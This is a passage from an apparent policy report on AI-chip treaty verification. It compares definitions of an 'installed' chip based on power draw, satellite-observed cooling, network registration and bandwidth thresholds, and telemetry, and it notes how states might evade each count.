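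Even with declared sites, the parties have to decide whether to count racks in positions without power. Amazon had space at some of its sites for racks it couldn't power. If it moved a rack from the warehouse into one of those spaces, the count would rise by 72 chips, although the rack could do no more than before. It seems better to count such racks and accept some overcounting. If a position counted only once power and coolant reached it, an owner could fill a hall with racks, leave the last connection unfinished and report no installed chips. An owner who dislikes the overcounting can keep the racks in the warehouse.

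The parties also have to agree where the hall ends, especially if owners store racks close to their data centres, as Amazon does. Under New START, diagrams fixed the boundaries of each site that inspectors could visit. A diagram of a data hall could also number every rack position, so that a rack in position 214 would count as installed and an identical rack in the loading bay would count as stored.

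A warehouse with a large power supply and a cooling plant needs little more than cables to become a working data hall, and classifying it as a warehouse would keep its racks out of the count until they were connected. The treaty could limit the power supply at storage sites to what lighting, security and handling equipment need. Inspectors could check this limit much more easily than they could open server trays, because a single GB300 rack needs up to 135 kilowatts and a few hundred racks would need a substation.

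## Counting a chip when it draws power

A chip cannot compute without electricity, so a treaty could count a chip as installed only when it draws power. This test would exclude racks in warehouses, such as Amazon's, and utilities already meter data centres' electricity. But "draws power" can describe several states, and an owner can move a chip between most of them within minutes.

### Four meanings of "draws power"

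A GB300 rack draws power before its GPUs do, because the operator turns on the compute trays last, according to NVIDIA's *System Control and Configuration*. Once the trays are on, the GPUs draw a little power while idle and much more when a job starts.

A treaty could count a chip once a live power feed reaches its rack, once its server is on, or once the chip draws more than its idle power. It could also count a chip if the site has enough IT power (electricity for the computing equipment itself) to run it, regardless of what the chip is doing. The table applies each definition to a GB300 rack already in a data hall.

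| State of the rack | Live feed | Server on | Above idle power | Site has power for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaker open, site has power to spare | Stored | Stored | Stored | Installed |
| Breaker closed, compute trays off | Installed | Stored | Stored | Installed |
| Compute trays on, no job | Installed | Installed | Stored | Installed |
| Running a job | Installed | Installed | Installed | Installed |
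| Breaker open, site has no power to spare | Stored | Stored | Stored | Stored |

The live feed is the easiest of these to inspect, because a breaker is either open or closed and an inspector can seal it. Whether a server is on is harder to check, because the owner can switch it on or off remotely.

A threshold at idle power causes the most trouble. Chips drop toward idle whenever a job pauses to load data or save its progress, so the count would change from second to second unless the treaty specified a period. The length of that period can greatly affect the count. Suppose an owner has 20,000 chips and runs half of them in odd weeks and the other half in even weeks. A snapshot would show 10,000 chips above idle. Counting every chip that went above idle in the past month would give 20,000, although the owner never runs more than 10,000 at once.

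Counting chips by the site's power capacity keeps the count from changing whenever a chip is switched on or off, but it gives only a total. If a site has power for 50,000 chips and holds 60,000, then 10,000 count as stored, with no way to tell which ones.

### How many chips fit on 100 megawatts

Lenovo rates a GB300 rack at 135 kilowatts, though it can peak at 155. The rating works out to 1.875 kilowatts per GPU, including a share of the rack's other equipment, such as its 36 general-purpose processors, which draw up to 10.8 kilowatts in total. At that rating, a site with 100 megawatts of IT power could run about 53,300 GPUs if it had no other computing equipment.

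An H100 can draw up to 700 watts but typically idles at around 70. A rack idles at a higher share of its rating than a chip does, because its switches, processors and fans keep running. A fifth of the rating is a reasonable assumption for the GB300 rack. Operators can also cap each GPU's power in software. A capped chip loses proportionally less speed than power, because chips run most efficiently below their maximum power. The table assumes that a GPU at half power keeps 70% of its speed.

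| Power per GPU | GPUs that fit on 100 MW | Work done, in GPUs at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Full rating | 53,300 | 53,300 |
| Half the rating | 106,700 | 74,700 |
| Idle, at a fifth of the rating | 266,700 | 0 |

The same meter reading fits any number of chips from 53,300 to 266,700. The amount of computing also varies, but it has a ceiling because every calculation takes energy and each type of chip has a maximum efficiency. If the parties know which chips a site uses, they can therefore use a power meter to estimate the most computing the site could be doing, but they can't use it to determine how many chips are there.

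Getting near that ceiling would be expensive. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute estimates the size of data centres, puts the cost of servers and networks at $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Doubling the number of chips on 100 megawatts would therefore cost about another $2.6 billion and yield 40% more work. Few companies would choose this if they could get more electricity, but more might under a treaty that limited electricity and not chips.

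The GPU count also depends on where the meter is. Epoch AI adds 14% to the power of AI servers to allow for other computing equipment, which would lower the estimate from 53,300 GPUs to about 46,800. A meter at the site's boundary also measures cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Data centers*, a database of 99 AI sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, puts total site power 20% to 50% above IT power. A reading of 100 megawatts at the boundary would therefore mean 67 to 83 megawatts for the racks, enough for 35,600 to 44,400 GPUs at full rating.

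Estimating the number of chips from power draw is harder when the type of chip is unknown. The cloud company CoreWeave told the US Senate Commerce Committee that by 2023 it ran more than 17,000 GPUs on about 10 megawatts of active power, or roughly 0.6 kilowatts per GPU. According to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1*, it had 250,000 GPUs on 360 megawatts by the end of 2024, or 1.44 kilowatts per GPU. An inspector who applied the earlier ratio to the 360 megawatts would have estimated about 610,000 GPUs.

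Newer chips also provide more computing capacity per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. That would raise capacity per megawatt from about 840 H100-equivalents to about 2,290. A limit set in megawatts would have to be lowered every year to hold computing capacity constant.

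Meters on individual racks reduce the problem but do not remove it. A GB300 rack that draws 67.5 kilowatts could have nine compute trays at full power and nine switched off, or all 18 at half power, so the number of chips drawing power could be 36 or 72. The chips' own power sensors could show which, but inspectors would then depend on telemetry. A rack-level meter reading can also come from heaters instead of computers. Engineers routinely test new data halls with load banks, which are large electric heaters that imitate the servers. An owner could move some chips to a secret site and leave heaters in their place without changing the meter reading.

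### Observing power from outside

Another state can learn something about power without the owner's permission. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect states to use satellites and intelligence work to broadly track each other's investment in computing and electricity, but they think these methods reveal little about what the computers are doing.

Epoch AI works mostly from public sources and commercial satellite images, so its estimates are a good guide to what an outsider can find out. Its analysts recognise a modern AI data centre from the outside by cooling equipment on the roof or along the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation. In China the substation is often inside its own building, with only the cables visible.

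The cooling equipment provides the estimate. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and the owner has to remove it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that chillers large enough to do this are hard to hide. Analysts identify the type of equipment, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans and the floor space. A model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then gives the heat that each unit can remove, and a simple formula turns this into IT power:

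IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, for which the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed almost exactly the same capacity, in gallons of water per minute.

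Most estimates are less precise. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's figure, although Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. When Epoch AI could compare the model's result with another figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the result was between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, it had already tuned the model on some of these data, so the comparison probably overstates the model's accuracy. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

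For a site with an estimated 100 megawatts, that means a range of 71 to 140 megawatts, or 38,100 to 74,700 GB300 GPUs at full rating. One estimate in five would fall outside this range. So a remote estimate can expose a declaration that is wrong by half, but an owner could add several thousand chips to a site of this size without satellites detecting the change.

Some errors are much larger. When the analysts first looked at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks use more power, but a state that wanted to hide a data centre might still choose it.

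Cooling equipment also shows what a site could run, not what it is running today. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to find out whether a data centre is operating. These images come closer to a real test of power draw, but a foreign government would need permission to fly the drones, and load banks look as warm as servers.

Documents fill some of the gaps. Backup generators burn diesel, so in the United States their owners normally need an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Grid operators announce large new customers, and companies publish their own figures. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI found six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and used 147. Each type of document has its faults, though. The largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than their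 peak demand, and many local governments don't put permits online. A country under a treaty could also stop publishing permits.

Small sites are another weakness. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It warns that sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. A site just below that size could hold about 50,000 GB300 GPUs.

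Two governments would also need to get the same answer from the same image. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own model privately. A treaty would need a written procedure for analysing images, including what to do when analysts disagree about whether an object is a condenser or a cooling tower.

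### Definitions from regulators, cloud companies and miners

The European Commission's data centre regulation has two measures of IT power. The "installed information technology power demand" determines whether an operator must report, and it includes each rack's full nominal demand, whether the rack is on or off. The "rated information technology load" is the largest load the site's power distribution and cooling can handle while keeping the service as reliable as its owner wants.

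Suppose a hall contains 100 GB300 racks but can power and cool only 60 of them. If all the racks count as installed, the installed power demand is 13.5 megawatts, but the hall can support only 8.1. An operator that cannot determine the first figure may report the second, as long as it says which one it used. This flexibility does little harm in energy efficiency statistics, but under a treaty it could leave 40 racks uncounted.

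The regulation also uses averages over the year, which would not work for a cap. If 40 of the 100 racks arrived on July 1, the operator would report a weighted average of 10.8 megawatts, which was not the true figure on any day. Annual energy use has the same problem, because a site drawing 100 megawatts for six months uses as much energy as one drawing 50 megawatts for a year. The rules on where to put meters would be more useful to inspectors. Operators must measure total energy where it enters the site and meter backup generators separately. They must measure the computing equipment's energy at the uninterruptible power supplies, the battery systems that protect servers from outages. They must also keep records of the meters and their locations for at least ten years.

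Cloud companies distinguish between power they have secured and power they can use. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* lists "over 850 MW of active power" at the end of 2025 and about 3.1 GW of contracted power, which the company expected to deploy over time. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company had over 1.7 GW of active power and over 4.6 GW of contracted power.

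Its competitor Nebius has used an intermediate category, connected power. Nebius' *Letter to shareholders Q2 2026* (2026) describes contracted power in a footnote as "secured by contracted land and power commitments", so undeveloped land with a utility's commitment to supply power qualifies. Connected power requires a building. Nebius (2025) told investors that it "means fully built", and a few months earlier, in a call transcribed by Fintool (2025), the company described it as "either active or ready for GPU deployment", so a connected data hall may contain no chips.

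Connected power resembles New START's count of launchers, including empty ones, while contracted power is more like a plan to build silos. At 1.875 kilowatts per GPU, and ignoring cooling, CoreWeave's contracted power would be enough for about 2.5 million GPUs and its active power for about 900,000. The difference is mostly chips that CoreWeave cannot run yet and may not have bought.

Bitcoin miners have a definition that fits single machines better. They measure capacity by hash rate, the number of guesses per second their computers make at the puzzles that secure the Bitcoin network. MARA, a large American miner, has reported an "energized" hash rate that includes machines that are connected to power but temporarily offline. MARA calculates this figure from manufacturers' ratings rather than measured output.

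A chip treaty could borrow this idea and count a chip from the first time it receives power in a data hall until inspectors see it leave. Switching the chip off would not change the count. START I had a similar rule, which counted a missile as still in its silo after a crew had removed it. The weakness is that somebody has to detect when a chip is first powered on. Miners and cloud companies readily announce this because a higher count impresses investors, but an owner whose chips are capped would prefer a lower count.

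### Alert status and the power switch

New START counted a missile whether or not it was ready to launch, so cutting the power to a silo would not have changed the count. To change the count, people had to lift a missile out of its silo, which takes time and gives the other side some chance of seeing it.

A power test adds a readiness condition that the owner can reverse with a switch. A country with 1,100,000 chips in its data halls and a cap of one million installed chips could turn off 1,400 racks, holding 100,800 chips, on the morning of the count and report 999,200. It could turn them on again that afternoon in minutes, far less than START I's 12-hour threshold for the "rapid reload" of a silo.

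Continuous metering would prevent this trick, because the country would have to leave the racks off all year to keep their chips out of the count. The country could still quit the treaty and turn on 100,800 chips the same day. Whether that is acceptable depends on the treaty's purpose.

The comparison with alert status also slightly understates the value of the power test. A missile on alert hasn't done anything yet, but a chip drawing full power is already doing the work that the treaty is meant to limit. If the aim is to slow the training of large models, a chip that is off for a year contributes nothing in that time, and a record of electricity used is close to a record of the work. But if each side wants to be sure that the other can't expand suddenly, it needs a count based on something that takes longer to reverse.

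### When the site has no power to spare

Supporters of a power test can reply that a site's lack of electricity is much better evidence that chips are out of use than a server being switched off. An owner can turn on a server with a command, but supplying a site with enough power requires transformers, cables, cooling and often a new grid connection. The owner cannot easily fake such a shortage or end it overnight.

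Construction times support this argument. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the large sites Epoch AI follows take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. These times are for whole data centres, so adding supply to an existing one may be faster.

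CoreWeave's results suggest that spending more does not, by itself, bring power into use much faster. In the third quarter of 2026, the company added more than 900 megawatts of contracted power but only about 200 megawatts of active power. It brought forward equipment deliveries and spent $14.5 billion, at least $1 billion more than planned, but did not change its year-end forecast for active power. In India and Indonesia, according to Global Data Center Hub, the difficult part is getting grid connections, transmission lines and permits on time, none of which the operator controls.

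Two things weaken the reply. First, an owner can divide the existing power among more chips. For example, a site might have 100 megawatts of IT power, 53,300 GB300 GPUs that use all of it, and another 20,000 in racks that have cables and coolant but no power left for them. The owner could limit every GPU to about 73% of its rated power and run all 73,300 within the hour. If each kept 85% of its speed, the site would do about 17% more work than before. The electricity shortage still limits the site's total work, but it doesn't prevent any particular chip from running. The owner could also switch off its oldest chips and give their power to the newest, which would raise the total by more.

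The second is that owners can generate their own electricity. In May 2026 Nebius announced a partnership with Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that produce power on site. The first project has 328 megawatts of capacity, and Nebius expected it to be running before the end of the year, partly because it depends less on new transmission lines. After cooling and other losses, that would be enough for roughly 117,000 to 146,000 GB300 GPUs running at full rated power. A power shortage that looks likely to last years could therefore end in months if the manufacturer has fuel cells to sell and the site has gas.

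A treaty could still take a lack of power into account if inspectors checked the supply often enough. They would have to check the grid connection, power distribution and cooling, as the European definition of rated load does. They would also have to check backup generators, which an owner might run alongside the grid for as long as the fuel lasted. Most of this equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it between inspections. New fuel cells beside a data hall full of unpowered racks would be a clear warning that the racks will soon be powered.

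## Counting a chip when it joins a high-bandwidth network

A powered chip can compute by itself, but training a leading model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A treaty could therefore count a chip as installed only once it joins a high-bandwidth network. Several laws and proposals already use network speed to identify large clusters to regulate, but not to decide when a single chip enters service.

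A chip joins the scale-up network when software in the rack's switches registers it, and it joins the scale-out network when a technician runs a cable from the chip's adapter to a switch.

### How a GPU registers on NVLink

NVLink switches serve a fixed group of GPUs, which NVIDIA calls an NVLink domain. According to NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning*, a domain is either one 72-GPU rack or two 36-GPU racks cabled together. Operators can divide a domain into partitions, which are groups of GPUs that can exchange data over NVLink only within the group. A cloud company might use two partitions to keep two customers apart.

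NVIDIA (2025) describes the registration process in a guide to the GB200 version of the rack. When the rack starts, a program called Fabric Manager detects the switches and GPUs. It records each GPU's slot in the rack and its 64-bit factory identifier, then sets up the data routes. By default, it puts every GPU it finds into a single partition for the whole rack, including GPUs in trays that technicians insert later.

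Each GPU also stores its own record, which contains a registration state and two identifiers. The state moves from "Not Started" through "In Progress" to "Completed". NVIDIA's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers* explains that all GPUs in the same domain share one identifier, and all GPUs in the same partition share the other. An inspector could compare these records with the switches' list of GPUs. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* includes such a list, with the identifier and slot of each of the 72 GPUs in a rack, and shows how to match it to the records in separate management software.

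In the usual set-up, a GPU can do very little before it registers. If the switches have found a GPU but nobody has assigned it to a partition, it cannot run a workload. Eight-GPU servers, which have their own NVLink switches, behave similarly. DigitalOcean's *How do I fix a "system not initialized" error on multi-GPU Droplets?* describes a fault on the company's rented servers in which all eight GPUs stay at "In Progress" and programs fail with an error message.

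But this restriction comes from the software, and the chip itself doesn't need the network. In a manual for eight-GPU servers, which the company has since extended to newer models, NVIDIA (2019) explains how to give a customer a single H100. The operator disables all 18 of the chip's NVLink connections and assigns the chip to a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on part of a real one. The H100 then works normally without an NVLink connection to the server's other GPUs.

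The table shows how the count depends on whether the treaty requires registration or an actual link to another GPU.

| State of the GPU | Can it run programs? | Registered? | Linked to another GPU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a 72-GPU rack, but in no partition | No | No | No |
| In a partition of its own | Yes | Yes | No |
| In a partition with other GPUs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In an eight-GPU server, with NVLink disabled | Yes | No | No |

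An owner could split a rack into 72 partitions of one GPU each. All 72 GPUs would be registered and able to work, but none would have an NVLink connection to another. If the treaty counted only GPUs with such a link, none of them would count. The owner could reconnect them within minutes, because a new partition takes a few seconds to set up and the GPUs then need only a reset.

Faults also change the count. According to NVIDIA's *NMX Manager (NMX-M) Documentation*, the software can "park" a GPU that has lost its NVLink connection while the rest of its partition keeps running. Operators can also move a faulty tray into a special partition for equipment awaiting repair. A sample printout in NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* covers seven racks, which would hold 504 GPUs if full. The software lists 492, of which 491 are healthy and one has no NVLink. An inspector would have to find out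 whether the other 12 were in trays that had failed to start or were missing from the racks.

### Adapters, optics and switches

Data going to another rack leaves a GPU through its network adapter. Copper cables work only over a few metres at these speeds, so longer connections use optical fibre, with a transceiver at each end that converts electrical signals to light and back. The fibre leads to a switch, which connects to further layers of switches so that any server can reach any other.

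An eight-GPU H100 server usually has eight adapters for this network, each carrying 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), for a total of 3,200 Gbit/s. A GB300 compute tray has the same total from four 800 Gbit/s adapters, so a rack of 18 trays has 57,600 Gbit/s. By comparison, a fast home internet connection carries about 1 Gbit/s.

A treaty could count a chip as joined when its cable is in place, when the switch port at the other end is working, or when the switches are set to pass its data on. The cable is the easiest to see, but an owner can turn off the port and leave the cable in place. Owners can easily produce port records. Nvidia's software for InfiniBand networks, for example, displays every port's speed and status. Under any of these definitions, a rack waiting for switches or optics would count as stored.

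In a partly cabled GB300 rack, it seems best to count all 72 GPUs once any of them has a working network connection. Suppose a technician connects 18 of the 72 adapters. The 54 GPUs without cables can still reach the outside through NVLink and their neighbours' adapters. The rack has 14,400 Gbit/s to the rest of the cluster, or 200 Gbit/s per GPU, which is far more than an internet connection provides.

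### Three definitions based on bandwidth

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required owners to report large computing clusters. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data centre, had network connections of over 100 Gbit/s, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Before that, BIS had proposed a rule to implement the reporting duty, published in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have raised the network threshold to more than 300 Gbit/s and dropped the condition that the machines share a data centre. Companies would have reported every quarter, including on clusters they planned to acquire in the next six months. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for clusters or for large training runs. It took comments until October 2024 but appears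 never to have issued a final rule, and the revocation removed the order the proposal was based on.

Both texts leave gaps that would matter in a treaty. The proposed rule sets a threshold of 10^20 operations per second but doesn't specify a number format. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and twice as many 8-bit operations, so it takes about 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold at 16 bits and about half that number at 8 bits. A cluster of 60,000 H100s would exceed the threshold only if measured at 8 bits.

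The network condition is also unclear. The machines must be "transitively connected", which means that if A connects to B and B connects to C, all three belong to one cluster. But BIS did not specify whether the 300 Gbit/s threshold applies to each cable or to each machine. An eight-GPU server with eight 200 Gbit/s adapters would fail the condition if it applies to each cable, but meet it if it applies to each machine, because the adapters total 1,600 Gbit/s.

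The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower bandwidth threshold. It counts chips as a cluster if they are in the same place, if they are in separate servers with a total of more than 25 Gbit/s of bandwidth between the servers, or if they are networked to do a job together. The same definition appears in *Article II*, part of a treaty text that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty's size limit of 16 H100-equivalents is twice the amount that the book describes as clearly safe.

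The next table applies the three definitions to single servers and to a group of 13,000 eight-GPU H100 servers, which together could perform slightly more than 10^20 16-bit operations per second.

| Hardware | 2023 order | 2024 proposal | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-GPU H100 server | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered (8 H100-equivalents) |
| One eight-GPU B300 server | Not covered | Not covered | Covered (about 18 H100-equivalents) |
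| 13,000 H100 servers in one data centre, 3,200 Gbit/s each | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The same servers in 13,000 buildings, 1 Gbit/s of internet each | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if they work together |

The scattered servers have as many chips as the data centre, but their slow links exclude them from both American definitions. In the draft treaty, they clearly count only because they work together on a job. This condition covers the right machines, but it is hard to apply. An inspector who finds a single server with eight H100s sees hardware that is legal by itself, and couldn't tell from its parts whether it is working with 12,999 others.

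Whether the scattered servers also meet the draft treaty's bandwidth condition depends on how inspectors measure bandwidth, which the treaty defines as a sum over separate hosts. If inspectors add up every internet connection in the group, 26 servers at 1 Gbit/s each exceed 25 Gbit/s, but if they measure each server's connection separately, no number of such servers is enough. The drafters seem to have meant the second method, since they chose 25 Gbit/s as a speed that hardly any connections outside data centres reach.

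### Training over slow links

The 25 Gbit/s threshold was based on the assumption that slow connections make training impractical. In April 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher's team works, tightened the definition because this assumption had become less reliable.

Fast networks matter because of how chips share the work of training. In the standard method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different data. A training run has many thousands of steps, and after each one the groups average their changes to the model so that all the copies stay the same. For a model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), at two bytes each, these changes come to 144 gigabytes. Sending them once takes about 0.4 seconds at 3,200 Gbit/s, 46 seconds at 25 Gbit/s and 19 minutes at 1 Gbit/s.

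Low-communication training methods let each group of chips take many steps before exchanging updates with the others. If the groups exchange updates every 100 steps instead of every step, they send about a hundredth as much data. But their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the final model may be worse for the same amount of computing.

So far the losses have been fairly small, but the models tested were well below the size of the largest ones. At the end of 2024, Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread over three continents and kept the chips busy 83% to 96% of the time, depending on how far apart they were. In 2025, Google researchers tested a low-communication method on models with up to 10 billion parameters. When they tuned it well, the results were close to standard training and sometimes better. Quality fell as they split the work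 among more groups, but the penalty shrank as the models grew.

The largest example is probably Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model released in March 2026. Participants trained it over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text), which took about 5 × 10^23 operations by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. BIS's proposed rule would have required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, about 200 times as many. These results show that slow links no longer rule out training a capable model, but nobody has publicly trained a leading one this way.

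MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reviews published experiments and uses a simulator to extend their results to larger training runs that nobody has attempted. The draft treaty already banned such training without permission, but the simulations suggested that groups of chips below the registration threshold could still do it. MIRI therefore added a second limit, under which a cluster also counts if its chips together have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

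MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model on unregistered hardware, and that a violator would need five times as many separate sites. These figures depend on the simulator, so they are less certain than the experimental results behind it. MIRI also relies on other safeguards, including whistleblowers, short-notice inspections, and a plan to gather almost all existing chips in monitored sites.

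The post doesn't explain in detail why memory makes such a difference, but it's probably because memory limits the size of the model each group can hold. Standard training needs roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 1,280 gigabytes is enough for about 80 billion parameters. To train a larger model, the groups would have to split each copy among themselves and exchange data at every step, which is difficult over slow links.

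### How many chips cross each limit

The number of chips needed to cross these limits varies greatly with the model of chip. The table uses 16-bit speeds of 990 trillion operations per second for the H100 and H200, 2,500 trillion for the GB300 and 148 trillion for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Their memory is 80, 141, 278 and 96 gigabytes respectively. (The GB300 figure is the usable memory that NVIDIA lists for a whole GPU.)

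| Chip | To reach 10^20 operations per second | To exceed 16 H100-equivalents | To exceed 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 17 | 17 |
| H200 | 101,000 | 17 | 10 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 7 | 5 |
| H20 | 676,000 | 108 | 14 |

The memory limit doesn't change how many H100s an owner can keep in one place without registering them. It has the greatest effect on chips with a lot of memory but little computing speed. For example, an owner could previously keep 107 unregistered H20s in one place and can now keep only 13.

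A single GB300 compute tray, with four GPUs, is under both of MIRI's limits, but two trays in the same building exceed both. The treaty would therefore cover even a small stock of spare trays.

The limit on H100-equivalents is also ambiguous, because *Article II* defines the unit either as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second or as a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The two measures agree for an H100, but a GB300 is unusually fast with 4-bit numbers, so it counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents by the first measure and 3.8 by the second. Seven GB300s would cross the limit by the first measure, but five would be enough by the second.

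MIRI started with a bandwidth threshold, found that it left too much out, and added a limit that inspectors can apply to chips with no network connection. This is some evidence against counting chips only when they have a fast connection.

### Serving models without a cluster network

The network test is more likely to miss chips that answer users' questions, because this work often needs no scale-out network. A server can answer questions by itself if it has enough memory for the whole model. At one byte per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters needs 500 gigabytes, and an eight-GPU H100 server has 640. The company can put a copy on each server and send each user to whichever server is free.

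The questions and answers passing between users and an AI server need very little bandwidth. A server writing replies to 1,000 users at once, at 100 tokens per second each and about four bytes of text per token, would send 400 kilobytes per second, or 3.2 megabits per second. Even if the formatting around the text made this ten times larger, an ordinary office connection could carry it.

Some services do use fast networks, because the largest models may not fit in one eight-GPU server, and because some operators use one group of chips to process the user's question and another to generate the answer, which requires moving a lot of data between the groups. Racks such as the GB300 NVL72 reduce the need for a scale-out network here too. Each rack's 72 GPUs have about 20 terabytes of memory in total, enough for models with trillions of parameters, and NVIDIA puts the NVLink bandwidth inside the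 GB200 version at 130 terabytes per second.

How much this matters depends on the treaty's purpose. If it limits only the training of new models, the parties might be content to leave these chips out. But serving and training have become harder to distinguish. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting many tasks and learning from the results, and much of the computing goes into the attempts. Chips on separate servers can generate these attempts and send back only the text. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025, with contributors around the world.

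Suppose the country in the earlier example uses 400,000 of its 950,000 running chips to serve models from servers with no scale-out connection. Counting chips when they join the scale-out network would include only the other 550,000. The country could then connect another 450,000 chips before reaching its cap of one million, and would be running 1.4 million in total. Counting chips when they register in the scale-up network would avoid most of this error, because the GPUs in an eight-GPU server or a rack normally have to register before they can run anything. It would still miss plug-in cards that have no NVLink and single GPUs whose links the operator has disabled.

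### What switches can reveal

The strongest argument for a network test is that the largest training runs still depend on fast networks, which need a lot of equipment. Inspectors can count the switches as well as the chips.

Two layers of 64-port switches can connect up to 64 × 32 = 2,048 chips if each chip has one connection and all the chips must be able to communicate at full speed at the same time. Each of the 64 lower switches uses 32 ports for chips and 32 for links to the 32 upper switches. A third layer raises the maximum to 65,536 chips but requires 5,120 switches and nearly 200,000 cables.

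| Layers of switches | Most chips | Switches | Chips per switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2,048 | 96 | 21 |
| Three | 65,536 | 5,120 | 13 |

If an owner declares 10,000 networked chips and inspectors find 5,000 such switches, the site's network can serve several times as many chips as the owner declared. The owner would have to explain what the extra switches are for. This check is useful because inspectors can do it without opening any compute trays.

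The ratio is only a rough guide, though. An owner who accepts a slower network can use fewer switches, and newer switches have more ports. Ethernet switches are also common in data centres that do no AI work. Google's TPUs connect mostly to each other, in a grid, so a large group of them needs far fewer switches than the same number of GPUs. A treaty would need a separate ratio for each design and would have to update these ratios.

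Switches also can't show which chips belong in the count on a particular day, because an owner can disconnect a chip by turning off its port with a command. In the three-layer network, turning off one switch in the lowest layer disconnects 32 chips. If the treaty counted only working connections, an owner who was 3,200 chips over the cap could get down to the cap by turning off 100 switches before the inspectors arrived.

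Uncabled racks take longer to bring back into use than racks that are only switched off. The 1,000 uncabled racks in the earlier example need one cable for each of their 72,000 GPUs. If the switches are already in place and a technician needs two minutes per cable, the work takes 2,400 hours of labor. A team of 40 could finish in seven and a half working days, and a larger team could do it faster. That is much longer than the few minutes needed to switch on a rack, but short for a treaty meant to give the other side time to react.

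### A launcher's link to its command system

A missile crew needs orders before it can fire, so a nuclear force also depends on a communications network. New START's count depended on neither a working link to that network nor the missile's readiness. A silo still counted as deployed if its communications failed, and so did the loaded tubes of an operational submarine out of radio contact.

There were good reasons to leave such a condition out. Neither country would have let the other examine its command system, and either could have reconnected a missile without the other noticing. Requiring a connection to the scale-out network raises similar problems. The network's layout can reveal how a company trains its models, which the company will want to keep secret, and the chip's owner can restore a connection from a keyboard.

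In one respect, a network condition makes more sense for chips than for missiles. Twenty missiles in separate silos can do as much damage as 20 that share a communications line, but 20,000 chips in one fast cluster can train a model that the same chips would struggle to train as 2,500 separate servers. Knowing how chips are networked would therefore help the other side judge what they can do together. A chip treaty could record the network connections at each site without using them to decide whether a chip is installed, much as New START had a separate count for warheads.

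The comparison with New START also supports counting chips that have no connection. The treaty counted missiles that could not receive orders, even though they were useless until someone restored the link. A disconnected server is more useful than such a missile, because with eight GPUs it can still serve a thousand users.

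## Counting a chip when it reports through telemetry

Operators already collect status data, or telemetry, continuously from the chips in their data centres. A treaty could count a chip as installed while its reports reach whoever keeps the count. No other test could cover a million chips every day without inspector visits. But an owner can stop a chip's reports with a command, and a missing report has many possible causes.

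### From the chip to an outside body

A telemetry report begins with sensors inside the chip that measure its temperature and power. The driver, the software that lets the server's operating system control the chip, reads these sensors and adds the chip's serial number, how busy it is, any memory errors and whether its network links are up. All of this requires the server's main processors to be running.

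The tray's management controller, which runs on standby power, can also send data. If the operating system has crashed but the GPUs still have power, the controller can usually read their temperature and power draw directly. If the tray is off, the controller can still respond and may have a list of the parts it last found, but it can't get live readings from the unpowered GPUs.

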